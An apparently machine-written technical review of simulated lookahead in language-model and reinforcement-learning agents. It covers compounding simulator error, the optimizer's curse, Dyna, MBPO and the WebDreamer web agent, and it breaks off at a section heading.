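# Short simulated lookahead anchored by real execution in language-model agents

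## Language-model agents, simulators and exploited simulator error

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a website, a file system or a game, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Some agents also predict what an action would do before they take it. Predictions take few resources and change nothing in the environment, but some are wrong, and an agent that searches widely among them tends to choose an action that looks good only because the prediction is wrong. To address this, developers have borrowed short simulated lookahead anchored by real execution from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. The agent predicts a few steps ahead, takes a real action, and uses the result to correct its predictions. In reinforcement learning, programs simulated short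 sequences of steps that started from points in their real experience.

### The loop of action and observation

An observation is what the agent sees of the environment after an action, such as the text of a web page, the output of a command, or the result of a database query. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, and here it is usually the language model itself. Actions and observations alternate until the agent finishes the task or gives up.

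An agent might book a non-refundable train ticket in five steps: searching for a connection, picking a departure, picking a fare, filling in the passenger's details, and paying. After each of the first four steps, the site returns a new page and the agent can still go back and choose differently. Payment is an irreversible action, meaning a real action whose effects can't be undone, or only with great difficulty or expense. Websites contain many such actions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, list submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as examples from Amazon alone.

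The agent seldom sees the whole state of the environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a system without producing any informative output. On the ticket site, someone else may buy the last seat at the quoted price while the agent is typing the passenger's name, and the page will look the same.

### Simulators, rollouts and lookahead depth

A simulator, usually called a world model in the research literature, predicts the next observation from the current one and a proposed action. A language model can do this because observations on websites and in file systems are mostly text or convert easily into text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) defines such a simulator as a text generator that takes a description of the environment, the history of actions and observations, and the proposed action, and writes the observation that would follow.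 The team's own simulator, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web pages and Android phones. In one example, an agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, and the simulator writes the code of the checkout screen that would appear, without anything being bought.

A rollout is a sequence of actions and the resulting observations. The environment supplies the observations in a real rollout, and the simulator supplies them in an imagined one. Lookahead depth is the number of steps the agent imagines before it acts or ends the rollout. On the fares page of the ticket site, an agent with a lookahead depth of one imagines the page it would see after choosing each fare. With a depth of three, it also imagines filling in the form, paying, and reading the confirmation.

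The agent needs a score for each imagined outcome to choose between them. It often gets this score from a second call to a language model, which is instructed to judge how far the outcome advances the task. Errors in the score come from both the simulator's prediction and the model's judgment of it.

### Compounding error

Suppose a simulator of the ticket site predicts each page correctly with probability 0.9, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it predicts all five pages correctly is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so about four in ten imagined bookings contain an error. In general, the probability of at least one error is one minus the product of the per-step probabilities of being correct (Song and Cai, 2026, *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*).

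Measured accuracies fall on both sides of 0.9. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often a simulator predicted the next observation exactly. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, a small model they had trained on recorded transitions did so 99.9% of the time, which would make five correct predictions in a row nearly certain. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that is more like the ticket site, the same kind of model did so 79% of the time, which would give five in a row only 31% of the time. Exact match is a strict test, because a predicted page can differ from the real one in words that do not matter to the task.

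Independent errors are an assumption for illustration, and there is reason to doubt it because the simulator predicts each page from text that includes the pages it has already imagined. If it wrongly shows free cancellation on the cheapest fare, it may well generate a form and a confirmation consistent with that mistake. Song and Cai describe an agent that predicts a door has opened when it is still shut, then plans its way through the next room. For this reason, they present their formula as a reference point rather than a bound.

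In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach a similar view of the errors agents make over whole runs. They call independent compounding a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed. In one test they discuss, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. An average error rate per step would not show that pattern.

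### Selection among noisy predictions

Compounding error is a problem even for an agent that imagines only one course of action. An agent that imagines several and takes the one that looks best also tends to overestimate the value of its choice. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that three options are equally good, and that each estimate is right on average but noisy. The highest estimate will usually be too high. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest of three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten exceeds it by 1.54.

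*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these numbers and gives a short proof that also covers unequal options. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

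An agent that searches inside a simulator also picks the highest-scoring of many options. If it has three possible actions at every step, three steps of lookahead give 27 sequences. If all 27 are equally good, the highest score is an overestimate by about 2.0 standard deviations. The noise also grows with depth, because the score of a three-step rollout contains the errors of three predictions. If every step adds independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation of the score grows with the square root of the depth. The last column of the table combines both effects.

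| Lookahead depth | Sequences (3 actions per step) | Chance that a whole rollout is right (0.9 per step) | Overestimate, in standard deviations of the score | Overestimate, in units of one-step noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.81 | 1.49 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 3.5 |

The overestimates in the table are on the high side, because equal true values are the worst case. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the overestimate among three options at 0.54 standard deviations when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and at 0.21 when they lie two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation model. Correlation between the simulator's errors matters too. Nine of the 27 sequences begin with the same first action and share any error the simulator made there. If the simulator wrongly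 predicts that the site accepts the user's card, the mistake raises every fare's score equally and does not affect the choice between them.

An overestimate does not always do harm. If the three fares are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the one with the most inflated score. It loses when the fares differ and noise gives a worse one the highest score, which in Smith and Winkler's example happens 27% of the time at a spacing of one standard deviation. It can also lose when it compares an inflated score with the value of not acting, and buys a fare when it would have done better to ask the user.

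Simulator mistakes are often cruder than bell-shaped noise. Suppose one imagined sequence in ten contains a mistake, such as the invented free cancellation, that makes it look better than any sequence without one. An agent that follows a single sequence will act on such a mistake 10% of the time. If the mistakes are again independent, an agent that picks the best-looking of three sequences will do so 27% of the time, and one that picks from 27 sequences will do so 94% of the time. Mistakes that make a good fare look bad do not offset these, because the agent passes over the fare and never sees the evidence that would have exposed the error.

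An exploited simulator error makes an action look better than it is, and the agent's search selects the action because of that error. Training can also exploit such errors, since a policy that practises inside a simulator is rewarded for actions the simulator overrates. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats this as a problem of decision-making as well as prediction, and cites an earlier name for it, "hallucinating value". It also concludes that none of the known mitigations eliminates compounding error.

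### What a short lookahead gives up

Cutting the lookahead from three steps to one reduces both problems, as the table shows. Fewer predictions depend on earlier predictions, and the agent compares fewer sequences, so it is less likely to choose one because a simulator error makes it look better than it is. But the agent can't see consequences beyond that one step. On the fares page, an agent with a depth of one compares the forms that follow each fare. It doesn't see the baggage charge that the site adds at payment or the line in the confirmation that rules out a refund.

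A better simulator does not fix this. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner on simulated robot arms, using the real simulation program as a perfect predictor. The planner imagined five steps ahead and preferred the actions that brought the arm and objects closest to a target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. The problem was the score, because a good first move sometimes takes the gripper further from the target, and a short rollout ends before the detour brings it closer. A language model scoring a web page can recognize progress that a distance measure misses, so these numbers need not carry over to language-model agents. But the ticket agent is vulnerable to the same fault if its scorer treats a low price on the fares page as progress.

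An intermediate lookahead depth often works best. *HaM-World* (2026), a study of planning in simulated control tasks, found that the best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was between 9% and 86% lower than at the system's usual depth of six, and planning took three to five times as much computation. Each step in these tasks is a small motor command, unlike a click on a website, so the general pattern is more useful for language-model agents than the exact numbers.

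The best lookahead depth depends on how accurate the simulator is. *POMRL* (2022) describes a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues on planning with a model estimated from data. They control the horizon through a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay; a factor of 0.9 corresponds to an effective horizon of about ten steps. When the model is estimated from few observations, a smaller factor gives better real results, even if the planner's true goal lies further off. In *POMRL*'s own experiments, going from 5 to 50 samples per task lowered the planning loss and lengthened the best horizon. Real observations can therefore both correct the simulator and make deeper lookahead worthwhile.

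### Replanning and re-grounding

Real execution enters the process in two ways. The first is replanning, in which the agent executes only the first action or actions of its plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. The standard form is model predictive control, which control engineers were already surveying in 1989. Gu and colleagues describe it for web agents. The agent simulates possible futures for each candidate action over a fixed number of steps, scores them, executes the highest-scoring action, and repeats from the new observation.

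Re-grounding means correcting the simulator's starting state, memory or weights with new real observations. If the simulator predicted a fare of 49 euros and the real page shows 61, the developer's system can start the simulator's next prediction from the real page. It can also store a note that this site adds a booking fee, for the simulator to use on later visits, or update the simulator's weights by training it on the click and the two pages. Replanning from a real page already resets the starting state, but without a note or further training, the simulator can make the same mistake at the next booking.

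In the ticket example, an agent that replans after every step, using one-step lookahead and a simulator that is right 90% of the time, still has a 41% chance of at least one wrong prediction over five steps. Replanning helps because no prediction rests on an earlier mistake and the agent discovers each mistake after a single step. For the first four steps this is nearly as good as having no error, because the agent can go back. It can't undo the payment, so the real observation arrives too late and the full 10% risk of a wrong prediction remains. When an agent should take a real step therefore depends on whether it can undo that step.

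Replanning also cannot make up for rollouts that are too short to reach the goal. In a variant of the robot experiment with a learned simulator and a distant goal, Alrasheed and colleagues compared planning only from the first observation with replanning after every step. Replanning raised success from 23% to 30% with five-step rollouts, and from 36% to 52% with thirty-step rollouts. Fresh observations showed the planner where it was, which helped more when its rollouts were long enough to reach the goal. When the researchers kept the short rollouts but added intermediate targets five steps apart, taken from an expert's run, success reached 76%. An agent on the ticket site may get some targets of this kind from the site itself, which divides the booking into pages.

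Replanning after every action takes computation, and some tasks do not need it. Chen and colleagues report that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that reasoned afresh at each step. They used a third to a half as many tokens.

An agent can sometimes re-ground its simulation without changing the environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) considers shared business systems, where trying out several plans for real is unsafe because a record deleted in one trial run is gone for every parallel run. Its simulator can make read-only queries to the live system before predicting what an action would return. In simulated retail customer service, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, the agent completed 67% of tasks with this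 simulator and a single candidate plan, compared with 10% with a simulator that worked from a fixed prompt. Choosing among 16 candidates raised these figures to 89% and 19%.

Wider search inflates the winner's score, but in those last results it also found better plans, even with the poor simulator. When candidates differ greatly in true value, the gain from choosing among them can outweigh the harm from errors that overrate some of them. Read-only queries are limited because they show the system as it is before any imagined action. The simulator still has to infer what the second and third imagined steps would find, and its errors can compound from there. On the ticket site, such a query could confirm the price and refund terms before payment, but not whether the payment will go through.

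Experiments are needed to measure how much of a simulator's error real observations remove, and how many real actions an agent must take to obtain them. The answers will differ between a site where every click can be undone and one where the fifth click makes an irreversible payment.

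## Dyna and short model rollouts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers ran experiments of this kind long before language-model agents existed, in mazes and on simulated robots where a wrong action did no lasting damage. Richard Sutton established the approach around 1990 with Dyna, a design in which a program acts in its environment, learns a simulator from the results, and practises in that simulator between real actions. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) presents it as a way to plan with simulators that are often incorrect.

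### The Dyna loop

A Dyna program repeats four steps:

1. It takes a real action and observes the next state and the reward.
2. It updates the simulator with what it observed.
3. It updates its policy and its value estimates, which are predictions of the reward still to come from each state.
4. It picks other states, asks the simulator what an action there would lead to, and applies the same updates to the imagined results.

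In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the loop on a 6-by-9 maze with a reward only at the goal, using 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps per real step. With 100, the program usually found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without imagined steps, it improved much more slowly because each trip taught it only one more step of the route, counting back from the goal.

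Sutton then changed the maze during the run. In one experiment he blocked the short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna reliably found the new route after about 800 time steps, while an older version earned almost nothing more. In another experiment he left the known route open and added a shortcut. Only one version found it, the one that gave a bonus to actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus also made the program sometimes take poor actions just to check them.

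The simulator erred in opposite directions in the two experiments. After the blockage, it was too optimistic about the old route, and the program discovered the error by following its plan. After the shortcut opened, the simulator was too pessimistic about squares the program had no reason to visit. An agent that acts on its plans will therefore find errors that make a route look better than it is, but it has to explore on purpose to find errors that make a route look worse.

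### Branched rollouts in MBPO

Sutton's simulator was a table with an entry for every square and action. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) applied the same loop to simulated robots, whose states are lists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds. Its algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), uses seven neural networks as the agent's simulator. The networks are trained on the agent's real experience to imitate the environment, which is itself a physics program called MuJoCo.

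Earlier methods often started imagined rollouts at the beginning of the task, so to practise the 500th step, the agent first had to imagine the previous 499, with errors compounding along the way. MBPO stores every state the agent has visited in the real environment, picks some at random, and imagines only k steps from each. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts. Because they start from real states, the agent can practise the 500th step from a real 499th state, and lookahead depth doesn't depend on the length of the task.

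MBPO generates 400 such rollouts for every real step. It trains the policy on them with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that normally learns from real steps alone. Having this much model-generated data allows 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, more than is usually stable with SAC.

### The bound on return

Janner and colleagues derived a lower limit on how well a policy will do in the environment, given how well it appears to do in branched rollouts:

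η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2·r_max · [ γ^(k+1)·ε_π / (1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)·ε_π / (1−γ) + k·(ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1−γ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The new policy, which the agent is training |
| η[π] | Its true return: the expected sum of rewards in the environment, with later rewards discounted |
| η_branch[π] | Its return under the branched scheme, where the old policy acts in the environment up to a branching point and π then acts in the simulator for k steps |
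| r_max | The largest reward possible in one step |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 |
| k | The rollout length, or lookahead depth |
| ε_π | The largest difference, over all states, between the action probabilities of π and those of the old policy that collected the real data |
| ε_m | The simulator's average error in predicting the next state and reward, in states the old policy visits, taken at the time step where it is worst |

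Both ε terms are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The terms containing γ^k sum to γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ)² and shrink as rollouts get longer. They arise because rollouts start from states the old policy visited, which matters less once the new policy has taken more steps of its own. The last term grows in proportion to k because every imagined step adds simulator error.

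Lengthening a rollout from k to k+1 steps reduces the first part by γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) and increases the last part by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). Since γ^k is at most 1, the increase is always at least twice the reduction. The guarantee is therefore strongest at k = 0, where the simulator is not used.

The trouble comes from the 2ε_π in the last term. It is there because the analysis assumes nothing about how well the simulator generalizes, so any change in the policy might lead to states where predictions are bad. Janner and colleagues checked this by training a simulator on one policy's data and measuring its error as the policy moved away. The error rose, but it rose more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data. They then replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the simulator's error under the new policy, which they estimated from the measured slope. The constant 2 in the middle term also drops out:

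η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2·r_max · [ γ^(k+1)·ε_π / (1−γ)² + γ^k·ε_π / (1−γ) + k·ε_m′ / (1−γ) ]

An extra step now improves the guarantee whenever the simulator error ε_m′ is smaller than γ^k·ε_π, where ε_π is the policy change. With γ = 0.99 and a policy change of 0.10, the best length is 23 steps for a simulator error of 0.08 and 69 steps for an error of 0.05. If the error is above 0.10, the best length is zero.

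The bound is useful for showing which quantities to compare, but these lengths should not be taken literally. In the 23-step case, the bound subtracts about 1,955 times r_max, but no policy can earn more than 100 times r_max, so it guarantees nothing about the actual return. Janner and colleagues chose their own rollout lengths by experiment.

### Rollout lengths and results

On three of the six tasks, MBPO used one-step simulated rollouts throughout training. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rollout length grew from 1 to 15 steps as the simulator improved. On Ant and Humanoid, it grew from 1 to 25. The full tasks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

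On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million, and its final performance was close to that of the best methods without a simulator. On Hopper, rollouts fixed at one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the simulator was still fairly accurate at that length. With 500-step rollouts, the policy did not learn effectively.

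Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited simulator errors. They compared a trained Hopper policy's returns in the simulator and in the environment, and the two agreed closely. Across the tasks, the simulator tended to underestimate the real return, whereas one would expect it to overestimate the return of a policy that had learned to exploit it.

Later tests on other tasks were less favourable. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) reproduced MBPO's success with one-step rollouts on the original kind of task, then ran it on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On six of them, MBPO's policy never outperformed a random one, although SAC alone made progress. Because the rollouts were only one step long, compounding error could not be the cause. They concluded that the gap in performance was fundamental.

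A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the failure to two faults in the simulator. First, it learned to predict states and rewards together, and because their scales differed, the rewards had so little weight in training that it predicted rewards near zero. Imagined steps made up 95% of the policy's training data, so these predictions outweighed the correct rewards in the real steps. Second, the simulator predicted changes in the state instead of the next state, which was less reliable on these tasks. After Barkley and Fridovich-Keil corrected both faults, the method beat SAC on five of the seven tasks they now counted as failures.

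MBPO collected the true reward after every real step and regularly retrained its simulator on these rewards, but the training procedure gave them too little weight to remove the simulator's error. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on real observations to correct a simulator.

### Cutting rollouts where the simulator is uncertain

MBPO uses the same rollout length from every starting state, although a simulator is usually more accurate near states that appear often in its training data. Later methods assess each imagined step separately. Because the real outcome is not available, they estimate error from disagreement among the simulator's networks. Networks trained on slightly different samples of the data tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce.

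Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, rank imagined steps by this disagreement and discard the most uncertain ones, a method called masking. They tested maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10 steps. At one step, their algorithm, M2AC, did about as well as MBPO. With longer rollouts, MBPO's performance fell rapidly, while M2AC's held up and sometimes improved. Discarding only the uncertain step and continuing the rollout worked better than stopping there.

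MACURA, the algorithm in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds a threshold or after ten steps. It learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks. Part of this advantage came from exploration, because only MACURA added random variation to its real actions in the main comparison. The threshold also needed tuning. A loose threshold let the policy exploit simulator errors, and a very strict one also destabilized training, probably because the remaining data were too narrow.

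Small errors can add up even if no single step looks uncertain. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) describes Infoprop, a method that keeps a running total of the information lost to simulator error and stops the rollout when the total passes a limit. This allows substantially longer rollouts. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on a small, unstable unicycle robot. The robot collected real data, a computing cluster retrained the simulator and the policy, and the robot then ran the new policy to collect more. After 11 minutes of real operation, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a model.

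Disagreement among the networks does not reveal errors they share. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested M2AC and MACURA, which both filter by uncertainty, on one of the tasks where MBPO had failed, making a humanoid robot stand up. Both methods also failed until the researchers fixed the simulator's training.

### Training rollouts and decision-time lookahead

Dyna and MBPO use imagined rollouts to train a policy, which then chooses actions from the current state without consulting the simulator. An agent that looks ahead at decision time instead imagines the results of several candidate actions and executes the best one, and it may never update its policy.

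During training, each update from a one-step rollout passes information about reward back by one state, so after many updates the value of the first square in Sutton's maze reflects a goal many steps away. Sutton points out that a series of these shallow searches gives the same result as one deep search. MBPO also learns a value function, which accounts for rewards after the rollout ends.

Unlike MBPO, one-step lookahead at decision time misses later consequences unless the agent's scorer already accounts for them. Without such a scorer, the ticket agent on the fares page will always miss the refund rule in the confirmation. MBPO's success with single-step rollouts is therefore weak evidence for using one-step lookahead to choose actions on live websites, as the web agent WebDreamer does.

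When a policy trains on thousands of imagined steps, random simulator errors partly cancel, but a consistent error becomes part of the policy and affects every later task. When an agent instead uses the simulator to choose its next action, one random error can make it choose the wrong action, but the policy stays unchanged.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The Dyna loop carries over easily to language-model agents. DynaWeb, for example, trains a web agent on both imagined and real experience. The numerical bounds are harder to apply, partly because the states are long texts. If a click fully determines the next page, the total variation distance between the simulator and the real site is one minus the probability that the simulator gives to that exact page. The simulator that Li, Wang and colleagues trained for WebShop reproduced 79% of observations exactly, which suggests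 an error of about 0.21. By the second bound, imagined steps would then help only if the new policy differed from the old one by more than 0.21. But this error includes differences such as a reworded heading, which a useful measure for web agents would ignore while still counting a wrong price.

Text observations are also less complete than a robot's stored state, which contains nearly everything a physics simulator needs to continue from it. A stored web page, for example, shows only part of the site's state, so a rollout that branches from yesterday's page may be wrong from the start, even though the page is a real observation.

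In many language-model agents, the simulator is a pretrained model with frozen weights, so the second step of Dyna's loop, updating the model from real experience, is missing. The agent can add new observations to the simulator's prompt, but the simulator's general accuracy does not improve with experience as MBPO's did. Pretraining partly compensates for this, because the simulator has already been trained on many web pages, whereas MBPO's networks started untrained. The simulator's errors also do not necessarily grow as the agent's policy changes, but developers have to measure whether they do on the sites the agent will use.

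Uncertainty cutoffs are harder to transfer. A calibrated simulator is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. A language model's word probabilities are a poor substitute for calibrated confidence because they mix doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing. Training several large models to compare their predictions takes a lot of compute. Sampling one model several times takes less, but all the samples may contain the same error about free cancellation. Masking like M2AC's only needs uncertainty scores that rank bad predictions below good ones. An agent might get such a ranking by checking whether sampled pages agree on the price and refund terms.

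Real data are also harder to collect on the web. Branching doesn't require resetting the environment, because the rollout restarts inside the simulator, but collecting real experience usually does. Ant's 300,000 real steps amount to at least 300 attempts, each starting from a reset. A live ticket site can't be reset after a payment. Developers can collect experience on a copy of the site instead, but then the simulator learns the copy's behaviour, including any differences from the live site.

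Finally, the agent may get only one attempt. Sutton's program usually followed the best path by its fourth trip, but a user who wants one train ticket needs the agent to book it on the first try. The agent can still use the first four pages of the booking to correct its predictions about the fifth, but anything it learns from the payment can only help with later bookings.

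## WebDreamer: one-step lookahead on live websites

WebDreamer is a web agent that predicts the result of each candidate action, carries out the action with the best predicted result, and repeats the process from the page that actually loads. Gu and colleagues released it in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Unlike Dyna and MBPO, WebDreamer does no training while it runs, so a real page corrects only the starting point of the next prediction.

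### How WebDreamer chooses an action

In the main version, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, does all the predicting and judging. WebDreamer repeats six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a screenshot of the current page and the user's goal, and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box.
2. A second call to the model discards proposals that are very unlikely to help. It must keep at least one.
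3. For each remaining action, GPT-4o describes in words how the page would change.
4. Another call judges each imagined result. It scores 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on the right track, and 0 otherwise.
5. WebDreamer simulates and scores each action several times and averages the scores.
6. It executes the action with the highest average and observes the real page.

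The loop ends when the model issues a stop action, reaches the step limit, or keeps repeating the same action. In one example, a user wants a disk from an online shop. WebDreamer simulates clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into the search box. It then clicks "Electronics", which has the highest score, 0.8. To look more than one step ahead, GPT-4o also proposes a next action on the predicted page and predicts its effect.

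Averaging reduces errors that vary between samples, but not mistakes that GPT-4o makes every time. The scoring instructions give some protection against exploiting simulator errors, because they include a warning that predictions may not match the real site and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. This helps the judge reject an absurd page, but not a plausible error, such as a predicted free-cancellation notice on a ticket site.

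WebDreamer has no special rule for irreversible actions. If paying for the ticket gets the highest score, it pays.

### Success on three benchmarks

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with two other agents that also used GPT-4o. One was a reactive agent, which chooses each action from the current page without imagining results. The other was a tree-search agent, which tries actions on the real pages, scores what it finds, and goes back to try others.

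VisualWebArena's tasks use three self-hosted sites: classified advertisements, a shop and a forum. The other two benchmarks use live websites. Mind2Web-Live covers 69 websites and Online-Mind2Web covers 136. Gu and colleagues sampled 100 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks to save money.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reactive agent | Tree search on real pages | WebDreamer with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 233 | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
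| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 26.0% | Could not be run | 37.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live | 104 | 20.2% | Could not be run | 25.0% |

WebDreamer completed 14, 11 and 5 more tasks than the reactive agent on the three benchmarks. If the runs are independent samples, each gain is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain any one of them. Across all three benchmarks, WebDreamer completed 118 of 437 tasks and the reactive agent 88, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. One-step lookahead probably helped, but the samples are too small to tell how much it helped on any one benchmark. The scoring adds some uncertainty too, because the automatic judge on Online-Mind2Web agreed with human judges only 85% of the time.

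### Why tree search needs a site that can be reset

On VisualWebArena, tree search completed 20 more tasks than the reactive agent, and WebDreamer completed 14 more. WebDreamer took far fewer real actions than tree search and about a quarter of the time.

| Site | Reactive agent | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 3.4 steps, 68 seconds | 9.9 steps, 749 seconds | 4.1 steps, 184 seconds |
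| Forum | 5.1 steps, 84 seconds | 13.6 steps, 972 seconds | 5.2 steps, 234 seconds |
| Shopping | 4.5 steps, 88 seconds | 11.4 steps, 786 seconds | 4.5 steps, 179 seconds |

Much of the extra time is spent backtracking. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), which introduced the tree-search agent, the program explores a different branch by resetting the site to its initial state and repeating every action that led to that branch. The browser's back button is quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

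Tree search works on a self-hosted shop, where a reset removes any orders the agent has placed. Live sites can't be reset this way, so Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on the other two benchmarks. WebDreamer can compare three fares without buying any, but its comparison depends on predictions.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a second agent with a similar trade-off. The agent samples 20 actions from GPT-4o and simulates the three most frequent with a small model trained on about 14,000 recorded page changes. A separate trained model scores the simulated results.

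On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on mostly self-hosted sites, this lookahead raised success from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search, starting from a different baseline, raised it from 15.0% to 19.2%. The gains were similar, even though tree search used the real result of each action and the lookahead used only predictions. The lookahead agent took 140 seconds per task, compared with 748 for tree search.

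### Looking two and three steps ahead

Gu and colleagues also ran WebDreamer with lookahead depths of one, two and three steps on their 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. All three versions beat the reactive agent, but the advantage was largest at one step, so they used that depth in their main experiments.

They traced the decline mainly to the actions GPT-4o proposed inside the simulation. The model tended to propose whatever would advance the task, even when the predicted page offered no such action. On the ticket site, the simulator might correctly predict an empty passenger form after the agent picks a fare. The imagined agent might then click "Pay now", although the form has no such button, and the simulator might still describe a payment page. If this happens after every fare, every imagined booking seems to be going well, and the judge can't tell which fare was right.

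This shared error inflates all the scores, unlike the independent errors behind the optimizer's curse. It hides the differences between the fares, so smaller random errors can determine the choice. A scale with only three levels makes ties more likely.

One remedy would be to check every imagined action against the buttons and links on the predicted page. This is difficult in WebDreamer because its simulator writes a short description of what changed instead of listing everything on the new page. Gu and colleagues also blame accumulated prediction errors for the decline, but they did not test the two causes separately. With only 100 tasks, part of the difference between depths could be chance.

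*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators for language-model agents, treats depth as the main design choice in this kind of lookahead. Imagine-then-Plan, a later system, sets its depth at each step instead of using a single fixed depth.

Chae and colleagues tried using real actions to look further ahead. Their agent simulated several candidate actions at each step to decide which to explore, then took those actions on the real site to search deeper. With three candidates per step, searching three steps deep instead of one raised the success rate from 17.1% to 19.6%. Searching one step deep with nine candidates did slightly better, at 20.5%.

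They attribute the weaker result for depth to a mismatch between search and execution. After finding a promising sequence, the agent had to repeat it on a reloaded page, where the same button could have a different identifier. Real observations kept errors from compounding during the search, but the agent still needed to return to an earlier page and find it unchanged, which a live site may not allow.

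### How much of the gain comes from simulation

An agent that proposes several actions and picks the best might do better than a reactive agent even without a simulator. Gu and colleagues tested this on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks by having the judge score the proposed actions directly. Success rose slightly above the reactive agent's but stayed well below WebDreamer's. Removing the filter from the second step also lowered success. They found that simulating irrelevant alternatives added noise when the best action was already clear.

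Chae and colleagues ran a similar test on 200 WebArena tasks, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions. Their agent completed 18.0% of the tasks without predicted results and 22.0% with them, a difference of eight tasks. When the simulator wrote out the whole next page instead of describing the changes, success fell to 14.5%, lower than with no simulation. A full page repeats much unchanged material, which makes the important change harder to predict and notice.

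*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because it ran three versions of the agent in the same software with GPT-4o as the policy. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the reactive agent completed 13.9% of tasks. Proposing five actions and ranking them without simulation raised this to 21.8%, and adding predicted results raised it to 28.5%. Simulation therefore accounted for a little less than half of the improvement.

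During training, the simulator in that experiment described the page it expected to follow an action. A second model then received the description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action. The simulator earned a reward when the second model picked the right page, so it learned to describe how one action's result differs from another's. It reached 80.8% accuracy on new examples, compared with 74.5% for the simulator that Gu and colleagues had trained for WebDreamer.

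GPT-4o reached 49.4%, no better than guessing. WebDreamer with GPT-4o still outperformed the reactive agent, so GPT-4o's predictions may have been better in that setting, where it saw screenshots instead of text versions of the pages. But the 49.4% score makes it harder to attribute WebDreamer's gains to accurate foresight. Chae and colleagues had found similarly that four leading models of 2024 averaged 55% when choosing between the real next page and a wrong one that resembled it.

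Accurate predictions would help such an agent choose actions. When Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true result of each of ten possible actions, it chose the right one 73% of the time, up from 53% without the results.

### Better simulators and modest gains

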